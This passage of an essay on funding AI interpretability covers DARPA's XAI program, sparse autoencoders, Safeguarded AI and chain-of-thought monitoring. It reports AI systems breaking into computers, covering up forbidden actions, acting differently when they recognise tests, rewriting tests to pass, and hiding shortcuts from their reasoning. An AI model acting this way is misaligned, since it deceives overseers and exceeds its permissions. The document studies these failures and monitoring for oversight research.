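If a unit is active over 300 pixels, wheels cover 500, and the two areas share 200, the match is 200/600, or about 0.33. The method adds up the areas over all the pictures before dividing. The researchers called a unit a detector for a concept if the match was above 0.04, a low threshold that many units exceeded for at least one concept.

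A high match only shows that a unit and a concept appear together. The MIT group therefore extended the method to networks that generate pictures, where it could switch units off and see how the pictures changed. When it switched off the units that matched trees, trees disappeared from pictures of churches while much of the rest stayed the same. This was better evidence that the labels described what the units did, and it didn't depend on whether a user found the explanation satisfying.

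DARPA deserves some credit for this line of work, because MIT was on BBN's team and Gunning and colleagues list both kinds of dissection among the program's techniques. But the idea was older than the program, and Gunning and Aha trace BBN's approach to a 2015 paper by Zhou and others at MIT, which found units that detect objects in a network trained only to recognize scenes. The paper that introduced network dissection appeared in April 2017, a month before the program's contracts began. So DARPA paid for further work on a promising idea by people who would probably have continued with other funding, perhaps more slowly.

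The approach lasted longer than most of the program's systems. Bau later helped locate and edit facts stored in language models, again by changing parts of a network and observing the result. Other researchers found that the original labels were too simple, because many units respond to several unrelated things, and began to look for concepts in combinations of units. But experimenting on a network's parts remained a central technique of interpretability.

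### Did the program change AI?

Research on explainable AI grew quickly after 2016, and Gunning and colleagues say that the program "acted as a catalyst", both among its contractors and elsewhere. The program certainly made the abbreviation XAI popular. It had appeared by 2004, in a paper about a US Army training simulation, but few people used it before DARPA did.

It's much less clear that the research needed DARPA. According to the program's managers, all three of its routes already had working examples by 2015. Deep learning was spreading into medicine, lending and policing, where people wanted reasons for decisions, and in 2016 the European Union adopted a data protection law that requires companies to give people meaningful information about some automated decisions. Google and IBM were building their own tools for looking inside networks. The two best-known software packages for explaining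 predictions, LIME and SHAP, came from the University of Washington, outside the program. Comparing the number of papers before and after 2016 can't separate DARPA's effect from the effects of these other developments.

A modest amount of work on the program's own software continued after the program ended. XAITK, a public toolkit, collects code, papers and lessons from the teams, and Kitware, a company on the Berkeley team, continued to develop its library for making heat maps. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, shows that officials there were still following the program a year after it ended, but not that they regularly used its software. Toolkits of this kind also go out of date quickly. Much of the code explained systems that recognize images or play games, and within two years of the program's end most attention had moved to language models.

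XAI does not seem to have changed the design of any leading AI system. Companies still build deep networks to perform well, and researchers try to understand them afterward. Many of today's models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks a little like what Berkeley wanted, but companies adopted the practice mainly because it improves the answers. This fits the managers' finding that explanation can help performance, but it did not result from their program.

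XAI paid for prototypes, but DARPA, unlike the Navy with its reactors, was not a regular customer for the finished technology. No branch of the military promised to prefer explainable systems once they existed, so a company that gave up some accuracy to make its system easier to understand had no assurance of a sale.

While XAI was still running, DARPA began to look for safety by other means. Its 2018 budget document describes Assured Autonomy as "an outgrowth" of XAI. Assured Autonomy aimed to guarantee that a learning system would stay within safe limits, which doesn't require a user to understand each decision. By 2020 DARPA was asking for almost as much money for it as for XAI. The agency has also kept looking for a readable alternative to deep learning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a more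 recent call for systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning and can give logical explanations. The call offers up to $2 million per project, about the yearly cost of one of the larger XAI teams.

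## Grants for interpretability since 2021

DARPA's explainable AI program ended in 2021. That October, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invited proposals for research on making deep learning systems safer. One of its topics was interpretability, the study of what a trained model computes, done by examining the model's insides. Interpretability researchers mostly want to know whether a model is doing what its developers intended, whereas DARPA's teams had wanted to give users reasons they could act on.

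Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, wrote the part of the call on that subject. The Defense Department had also tended to take its methods from the researchers it paid. In this case, the idea came from someone whose company was already working on it, which matters when judging what the grants added.

### Who has paid, and how much

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* reports that the call led to $14,459,002 in grants in April 2022, with 24 named recipients. Besides interpretability, the money covered honest AI, human feedback and risk forecasting, and the foundation does not break down the total by area. One recipient was David Bau, whose earlier work on network dissection had been part of the explainable AI program. The foundation later gave his university, Northeastern, another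 $562,128 over two years for work on interpreting large language models.

Open Philanthropy also gave $5 million to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research. This was a quarter of the $20 million that NSF planned to spend over two years on *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). According to the call, safety might in some cases require new ways of "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", but applicants could choose other methods, and nearly all of them seem to have done so. NSF listed 11 projects in its first awards, worth $10.9 million, and described none of them as mainly about interpretability. Several concerned robots, power systems or self-driving cars. The call funded very little interpretability work because it was broad, mentioned interpretability only briefly, and let researchers already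 working on safe control apply without changing direction much.

In 2024 Northeastern announced another, more direct NSF grant of $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric. The project, led by Bau, lets researchers experiment on large models they can't afford to run. A researcher sends instructions to record or change the numbers inside a model, and the service carries them out on its own processors. This helps with the access problem that Caleb Watney described to Congress, but only for models whose developers have published the weights.

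Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, issued a larger call for proposals that year. The foundation expected to spend roughly $40 million and was open to spending much more, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. One group of topics, "model transparency", covered practical uses of interpretability, monitoring a model's internal activity, and discovering the concepts it represents.

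The foundation's budget has grown greatly since then. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical safety research, security and training people for the field, so they give little indication of how much went to interpretability. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization that wants to use mathematical theory and careful experiments to give more confidence that AI systems will do as people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of that depends on its hiring and its need for computing. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also describes funding for a nonprofit that works on AI safety broadly.

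Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, runs an interpretability program in the form of a contest about deception, which includes flattering users and knowingly giving them harmful advice. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes red teams competing against blue teams, which must reveal deceptive behavior without knowing in advance what it is. A third-party notice, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, lists funding of $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years, with a deadline of May 26, 2026.

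In many interpretability papers, the researchers already know what they are looking for, as Rumelhart and colleagues did with their family trees. The blinded design addresses this weakness. DARPA's explainable AI program never managed a shared test, so this contest is an advance if it works. But a blue team might catch a deceptive model just by questioning it. To show that interpretability helped, the organizers would have to compare its tools with methods that examine only the model's output.

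The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund whose partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and CIFAR, the Canadian institute that backed Geoffrey Hinton. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 won grants. The three projects that UK AISI describes in detail are about the economics of incentives, more predictable training, and a new kind of system whose reasoning people can inspect. None is mainly about interpreting existing models.

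| Funder and program | Amount | Share for interpretability | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 call | $14.5 million | Not published | Funder |
| Open Philanthropy, later grant for Bau's group | $0.56 million | All | Funder |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | No project in the first awards mainly about it | Funder |
| NSF, National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | All | Recipient |
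| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | About $40 million expected | Not published | Granted AI |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 contest | $0.3–1 million per project | All | Third-party notice |
| UK AISI and partners, Alignment Project | £27 million | Not published | Funder |

The $562,128 for Bau's group is the only sum in the table that its funder reports as entirely for interpretability. Others exist, but nobody can add up what funders have spent on interpretability since 2021, because most of them report it as part of AI safety. Treating the billion dollars Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 as interpretability money would overestimate the field's funding many times over.

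### AI Forge

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, robustness against attack, and AI control, meaning ways to limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do. DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026, and DARPA (2026) quotes the plan's request as the reason.

DARPA's AI Forge brings companies, universities and agencies into a forum that chooses problems and pays universities to work on them. DARPA says it wants to make these problems less risky for AI companies to invest in later, without duplicating commercial research. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information but gives no budget. Granted AI expects projects to receive about $750,000 to $3 million and last up to a year, and says universities will have to release their work as open source.

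AI Forge has produced no research to judge so far. In late August 2026, 13 months after the plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the program's website, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first round of applications had closed by then, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, which also lists 15 challenges for researchers.

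The one-year projects are much shorter than DARPA's speech research, which the government supported for three decades. They may suit a field in which the models change every few months, but a new doctoral student will barely have started before the money ends. AI Forge also leaves out the Federation of American Scientists' recommendation that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI. The forum includes companies from the start, which DARPA's explainable AI teams never did, but no agency has promised to buy anything.

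### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of the interpretability research of these years relied on one method, the sparse autoencoder. Researchers used it to address the problem that many units in a neural network seem to have several unrelated functions. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many units, and these patterns overlap.

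Suppose a layer has only two units and represents three concepts, each with its own pattern:

```
French  = (1, 0)
law     = (0, 1)
cooking = (0.6, 0.8)
```

The first unit is active for both French and cooking, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a recipe produces the values (1.2, 1.6). These could represent cooking at strength 2, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, but they could equally represent French at strength 1.2 and law at strength 1.6. A sparse autoencoder is designed to favor the single-concept reading, because text usually involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent.

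The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the values inside the first. It has many more units than the layer it studies, and researchers call each of these units a feature. It does two calculations:

```
strength of a feature = weighted sum of the layer's values + a constant, or 0 if that is negative
rebuilt values        = sum over all features of (strength × pattern)
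```

It starts without knowing the patterns, and learns them by reducing this error over millions of examples:

```
training error = squared difference between the original and rebuilt values
                 + penalty × sum of the strengths
```

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 (0.1 × 2) for the cooking explanation and 0.28 (0.1 × 2.8) for French plus law. Both rebuild the values exactly, so the cooking explanation scores better. The penalty also makes the rebuilt values a little too small, even in this ideal case, because lowering the strength of cooking to 1.95 reduces the penalty slightly more than it increases the error.

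The autoencoder doesn't label the features it finds. Researchers, or another language model they use, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common, such as cooking. They can then test the guess by changing the feature's strength. In 2024 Anthropic increased the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

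Companies paid for most of the development of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic researchers described the problem of superposition in detail in 2022, and late that year a group at Conjecture, a London startup, tried using sparse autoencoders to solve it. In September 2023, a team that included volunteers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, showed that the method worked on small language models. Anthropic published its own, more detailed study a few weeks later, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon trained much larger autoencoders. EleutherAI's contribution is the best evidence that philanthropy played a role. The 2023 team used language models that EleutherAI had released for anyone to study, and EleutherAI's backers include Open Philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). But Anthropic published so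 soon afterward that the grants probably sped up the field by only a few weeks.

### What the method missed

Researchers test an autoencoder by replacing a layer's values with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting the next word. Ideally, it would get no worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's values this way, even with the best autoencoders, reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation from start to finish requires replacing the values of several layers, which probably makes the model's predictions even worse.

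Bushnaq thought many people outside the field had missed this because of how papers reported it. A language model's prediction error, or loss, gets harder to reduce as it falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Most papers treated the two as equal. An autoencoder could therefore miss half of a model's concepts, or even 90% of them, and still appear to lose very little. Leo Gao, who worked on autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the argument seemed true but that it was hard to convert loss into computing power accurately. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

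Anthropic tried a more ambitious version in 2025. It trained a replacement for part of a model, using up to 30 million features, then diagrammed how the features influenced one another to produce an answer. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of safety papers, the replacement matched the original model's output in about half of cases. Cynthia Rudin's objection to simple copies of opaque models therefore applies to these diagrams too. Researchers can check individual diagrams by experimenting on the original model, as Anthropic did, but they can't assume an unchecked diagram is right.

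Autoencoder features scored low for copying, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they often weren't the best tool for a practical job either. The team compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum that researchers train on labeled examples, for detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. The probe is far simpler and did better, especially on kinds of requests that were not in its training data. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority.

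Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, has a more basic objection. He thinks networks are easier to read than they seem, and if superposition isn't why units looked confusing, much of the field has been building expensive tools for a problem that networks don't have. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model from 2025, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main function when strongly active in a given direction, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found about 1.7% of units interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. He concedes that the new percentages depend on how many weak responses one counts. Other researchers dispute his reading, so it's too early to say that the autoencoder work rested on a mistake.

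If it did, funders had little chance of noticing, because they relied on experts who mostly accepted superposition, including Cammarata. Spreading grants across several methods would have protected a foundation better than backing the most popular one.

### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team would move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to work out a network's full mechanism. It would start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress by experiment. The team would specialize in interpretability but would not have to use it when something simpler worked.

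Anthropic followed a year later. For years, its interpretability team had mainly aimed to decompose networks into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still studies models in general terms, but at several levels of detail.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about models' behavior. Some Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to know what they were "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to how models reach their answers, so developers have more need to look inside them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its steps than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported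 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

Both companies still work on interpretability, and Anthropic still works on autoencoders. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a new version that averages over a whole turn in a conversation. But both teams have moved away from the goal of understanding a whole network. Watney's proposal for an AI counterpart to the Human Genome Project therefore looks harder to defend, because two of the groups best placed to lead it now have other goals.

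### Interpretability before a release

The best evidence of practical value comes from the tests Anthropic runs before releasing a model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's measured rate of misaligned behavior (acting against its developers' intentions) fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

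Lindsey's team used a technique called steering. To find a model's internal pattern for a concept, researchers can take its average activity on text that involves the concept and subtract its average activity on text that doesn't. For example, if two units average (3, 1) on the first kind of text and (1, 2) on the second, the pattern is (2, −1). Subtracting this pattern from the model's activity as it runs makes the concept less active. When the team subtracted the pattern for awareness of being tested, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%.

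Without this experiment, Anthropic might have accepted 0% as the true rate. The true rate might be higher than 8%, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness, or lower, because steering can also disturb other parts of a model's thinking and may have caused some of the bad behavior that way. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named this experiment as one influence on his team's change of strategy.

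*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that explains a model's internal values in ordinary language. The tool uses two copies of the model. The first learns to describe the values in writing, and the second learns to recover them from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy rebuilds the values badly, so training pushes both copies to make the text more informative.

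Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team checked these findings by other methods, which confirmed them. This check was necessary because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true explanations. In principle, the two copies could develop a code that looks like English but means something else. In a separate test, AI agents tried to identify what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

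At least one company has therefore used interpretability as evidence in its release decisions, but it's harder to show that this evidence changed a decision. Anthropic released both models, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have trained or restricted them differently without these results. Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to publish, though the Federation of American Scientists has suggested that governments could require companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing.

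### People and tools

Grants had some influence on who did this work. At least three of the people on Open Philanthropy's 2022 list, Samuel Bowman, Roger Grosse and Monte MacDiarmid, later worked at Anthropic. MacDiarmid also co-wrote a 2023 paper on steering language models by adding a pattern to their internal activity, which is close to what Anthropic did in its audit of Sonnet 4.5. The grant was probably not necessary for that audit, since several groups developed steering at about the same time and Anthropic would surely have learned of it from one of them.

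Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired employees away from EleutherAI at three or four times their pay, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025. Each departure is a success for a funder who only wants the leading companies to have more people who understand models, but a funder who wants outsiders to check those companies' claims has paid to train someone who is no longer an outsider.

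Companies have begun to train newcomers themselves. Anthropic's Fellows Program produced both the new autoencoder described in June and an improved "lens", a tool for reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released the lens's code and a public demonstration. Google DeepMind published more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models in 2024, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained copies for popular open models. Outside researchers therefore get many of their best tools free from companies, which saves funders money but also means that companies largely decide which methods outsiders can use on a large scale.

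The small research group Timaeus is a better example of what grants can start. It planned a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. *When you donate can matter more than where* reports that its first funding was $143,000 in August 2023, from people who give out other donors' money through Manifund, an online funding platform. Another fund added $455,000 that fall. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a later grant of $1,557,000. In June 2026, Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution.

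Timaeus probably would not have existed in this form without the first grant, because no large company was pursuing its approach and a six-month project can't wait long for money. But its growth mostly shows that later funders liked it, not that its method works. The example also has the same selection problem as CIFAR's support for Hinton. People discuss the $143,000 grant because the group later joined an organization with a $160 million grant.

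### Would companies have done it anyway?

Most of the central work would probably have happened without the grants. Cammarata and Olah found their well-known example of a unit that responded to cats and cars before Open Philanthropy's call, and Anthropic and OpenAI had interpretability researchers by the time the first grants went out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) described interpretability as a small field that was growing quite quickly, and advertised several jobs in it.

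Companies' reasons to invest in interpretability have grown stronger since then. A developer whose model breaks into another firm's systems has to explain why, to prevent a repeat and because governments will ask. Private investors are interested too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks to buy or work with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

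No company publishes what it spends on interpretability, but staff numbers give a rough idea. The paper on natural language autoencoders has 20 authors, all at Anthropic. If each cost the company $1 million a year, including salary and computing, the team would cost $20 million a year, as much as NSF planned to spend on its whole safety program over two years. A company can also let its researchers examine models whose internals are closed to outsiders. The comparison is crude, since not all 20 work on interpretability full time, but grants before 2025 were clearly a small part of total spending on interpretability.

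Companies seem less likely to pay for independent checking, since they have no obvious reason to help others find mistakes in the audits they use to justify a release. Schmidt Sciences' contest could show whether interpretability tools work when nobody knows the answer beforehand, and the National Deep Inference Fabric lets academics test a company's methods on open models. Companies do some checking themselves. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with autoencoders, and Gao and Nanda were quick to accept Bushnaq's criticism.

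It's too soon to judge what most of the money has achieved. The 2022 recipients have had more than four years, and NSF's first group about three. Projects in Schmidt Sciences' contest will run until at least 2027, and AI Forge's projects had not started in August. Most of Coefficient Giving's money is newer still. Before-and-after comparisons are also little help, because the whole field grew so fast after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

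Anthropic and Google DeepMind once led the attempt to understand a network completely, and both have since changed direction and now support it less. The work is well suited to public or charitable money because its benefits, if any, are years away and would go to everyone. But the two teams know the work better than any foundation does, and Google DeepMind's team moved away from it partly because the team's best method had disappointed. A funder would need a reason to think that they moved away too early. One possible reason is Cammarata's claim that networks were readable all along, which independent testing could check for a few million dollars.

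## Can money bring about AI systems that people can read?

Funders of legible AI usually want good research, but they also hope that people will be able to check AI systems by the time those systems become dangerous. This hope is based on the idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to human survival. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that governments could still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and therefore their order. For example, he wanted defenses against molecular nanotechnology weapons to exist before many countries had the weapons.

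Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for research policy in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommend advancing technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend against it, or replace it with something less risky. Legible AI could mean tools for inspecting neural networks, which could make them safer, or readable systems, which could replace them. Their main precedent is clean energy, which Watney also cited in his testimony to Congress, arguing that solar and wind power would be far less advanced if the US government had left investment to private companies.

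The comparison with solar power makes the AI funders' task look slightly easier than it is. Solar panels and coal plants supply the same electricity, so buyers give up little by switching. But a legible AI system that makes more mistakes is a worse product, at least for a buyer who never checks its work.

The argument for funding legible AI has three premises: that legibility reduces risk, that funders can advance it without advancing dangerous abilities just as much, and that people will use the result. There is good reason to accept the first, with some limits. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that people who can tell what a system is doing can catch its mistakes and unauthorized actions, and intervene. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes why this has become urgent. OpenAI's internal agents spent several days trying to get into computers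 belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

But a readable AI system reduces risk only if someone reads its reasons in time and understands them. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes. AISI also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

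### Does understanding AI also make it more powerful?

The usual objection to the second premise is that a developer who learns why a model fails can fix it and sell a better model. This objection is reasonable, since the managers of DARPA's explainable AI program found that making a system explain itself sometimes improved its performance.

However, a project can speed up both dangerous AI systems and reliable ways of checking them and still help, because the aim is to change the order in which they arrive. Suppose the dangerous systems will arrive in eight years and the checks in ten, which leaves two years without protection. A project that brings the checks forward by three years and the systems by one closes the gap, because both then arrive in year seven. If it instead brings the checks forward by one year and the systems by two, the gap grows to three years.

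Nobody can measure these numbers for a real grant, but a funder can ask who would use the results. Auditors would be the main users of a method for detecting whether a model is hiding something. An explanation of why a model makes arithmetic mistakes would mostly help the company that sells the model, and that company would probably have paid for the research anyway.

Checks can also speed up AI by making people more willing to use it. This is a benefit if the checks are reliable, but if they only look reliable, companies may give dangerous systems more access than they would give systems that nobody claimed to understand.

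### Were large rule-based systems legible?

A funder can try to replace deep learning with something more readable, or to keep deep learning as readable as possible. Replacing it makes sense only if the alternative stays readable when it grows large enough to be useful.

XCON is a good test of this because it was a large expert system in daily commercial use. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon developed it for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which began using it in 1980 to check customers' computer orders, add missing parts and work out how the parts fitted together. It grew from fewer than 1,000 rules to about 6,200 by 1987. Roughly half of those rules changed every year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. That is about 12 rules every working day.

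An engineer could read any one of these rules, but it was hard to predict how a new rule would interact with the others. A rule could take effect whenever its conditions matched the partly finished order, so a new rule might act before an existing one. MYCIN's 500 rules form about 125,000 pairs, while XCON's 6,200 form about 19 million. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, but anyone changing a rule has to know which others it interacts with. DEC's engineers found XCON harder and harder to change, and turned to a new language, RIME, that gave the rules more structure.

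XCON was still easier to read than a neural network. When it got an order wrong, an engineer could find the rules responsible, while a record of a network's calculations is an enormous list of multiplications. But an AI system that can converse, write software and do research would need far more than 6,200 rules, if anyone could write them at all. AI agents might now do much of the work of maintaining the rules, but people would then have to trust the agents' explanation of the rules' combined effects.

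### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, tried to make AI systems readable without having people write all the rules by hand. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began in 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple.

The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), starts from the weakness of ordinary safety tests, which cover only a limited number of situations. If an AI system that controls a power grid handles 3,000 randomly chosen situations without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 situations of that kind. But they learn little about how it would handle a storm unlike any in the test.

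Dalrymple wanted a "gatekeeper" that would let a system run only after someone had proved it safe enough. Experts and AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as the grid, and a safety requirement. Developers would then train a neural network to do the job in a way that made its behavior easier to verify. Finally, another AI would search for a proof that the network met the requirement, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof:

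```
let the system run only if, for every starting condition in the model,
chance of an unsafe outcome ≤ the agreed limit
```

Under one sample requirement, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming a person who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

The neural network stays opaque. People read the model of the world and the safety requirement instead, so both have to be correct. If the model leaves out the fact that ice can bring down power lines, the proof will still be valid, but the power may fail. Dalrymple wanted AI to help build the models, and cites Sutton's essay to explain why people can't simply write down a complete description of the world, as early AI researchers had hoped to do. The plan would therefore have replaced the usual way of deploying AI but still used deep learning.

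Dalrymple took the third premise seriously. One part of the program aimed to get an organization to use a safeguarded system in its real operations, to answer the objection that the economy would adopt mainstream AI whatever the alternative. He also hoped the leading developers would eventually agree to use their most advanced AI only with such safeguards. In his simplified model, this agreement could hold if the work took less than 15 years and meanwhile earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would be worth.

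The program changed course before it could test most of this. In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. The program would probably have chosen no team, because many of the abilities it wanted to fund now seemed likely to "come online soon by default".

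ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. It explained on a mid-2026 version of its *Safeguarded AI* page that it had thought companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which would have left room for a safer way to offer it, but companies did make it available. The first-round projects continued, including one by the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply chain and built mathematical models of the chain.

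Nora Ammann took over as director and published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann moves the £18 million into open-source tools that help AI agents produce software with machine-checked proofs, and concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The program now concentrates on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027. In December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams on its *Safeguarded AI* page to build critical security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking what they built.

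The new goal is much more modest, but it has a better precedent. Ammann points to an earlier DARPA program, HACMS, in which software backed by mathematical proofs withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter that could carry a crew. Such proofs have taken too much human work for most large programs, but AI could change that. ARIA also expects companies to use its tools to train better models, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of test cases. ARIA's program would then have users, but money meant for safety would also be making AI more capable.

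ARIA was right to stop paying for abilities that companies were about to supply. But its reason for stopping is discouraging for anyone who wants to replace the way companies deploy AI, because the companies advanced faster than a well-funded program could finish choosing its teams.

### Reading what models write

Keeping deep learning readable looks easier, because today's leading models already write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read these steps and flag any plan to do something the model shouldn't. When a problem is too long to solve internally, the model has to write out some of its working, so the text often contains real information about how it reached its answer.

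Developers can damage this kind of legibility by accident. During training, models sometimes get a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might rewrite the test the program was failing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its released models, in which a penalty for such shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

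According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to these shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number hidden from a reader rose from 112 to about 459.

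In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is only one small experiment, but the comparison makes it fairly convincing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the experiment as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A funder who paid developers for reasoning that looked honest could easily cause the same problem.

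Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring models even if every developer follows Google's policy. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better text prediction in the base model and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

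Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have found a similar trend in pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

Grants can't do much directly to keep models' reasoning readable, because companies decide how to train their models. If a company finds a better design in which the model rarely writes out its reasoning, it would have to give up some performance to keep that reasoning readable. Funders can still pay for measurements that show when reasoning is becoming less readable. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any other model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet. Funders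 can also pay for tools that read a model's internal activity, such as sparse autoencoders, though these have problems too.

### A hundred million dollars against the industry

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (2026). A funder with $100 million a year would have about 0.02% of that, but still several times what ARIA spends on Safeguarded AI in an average year.

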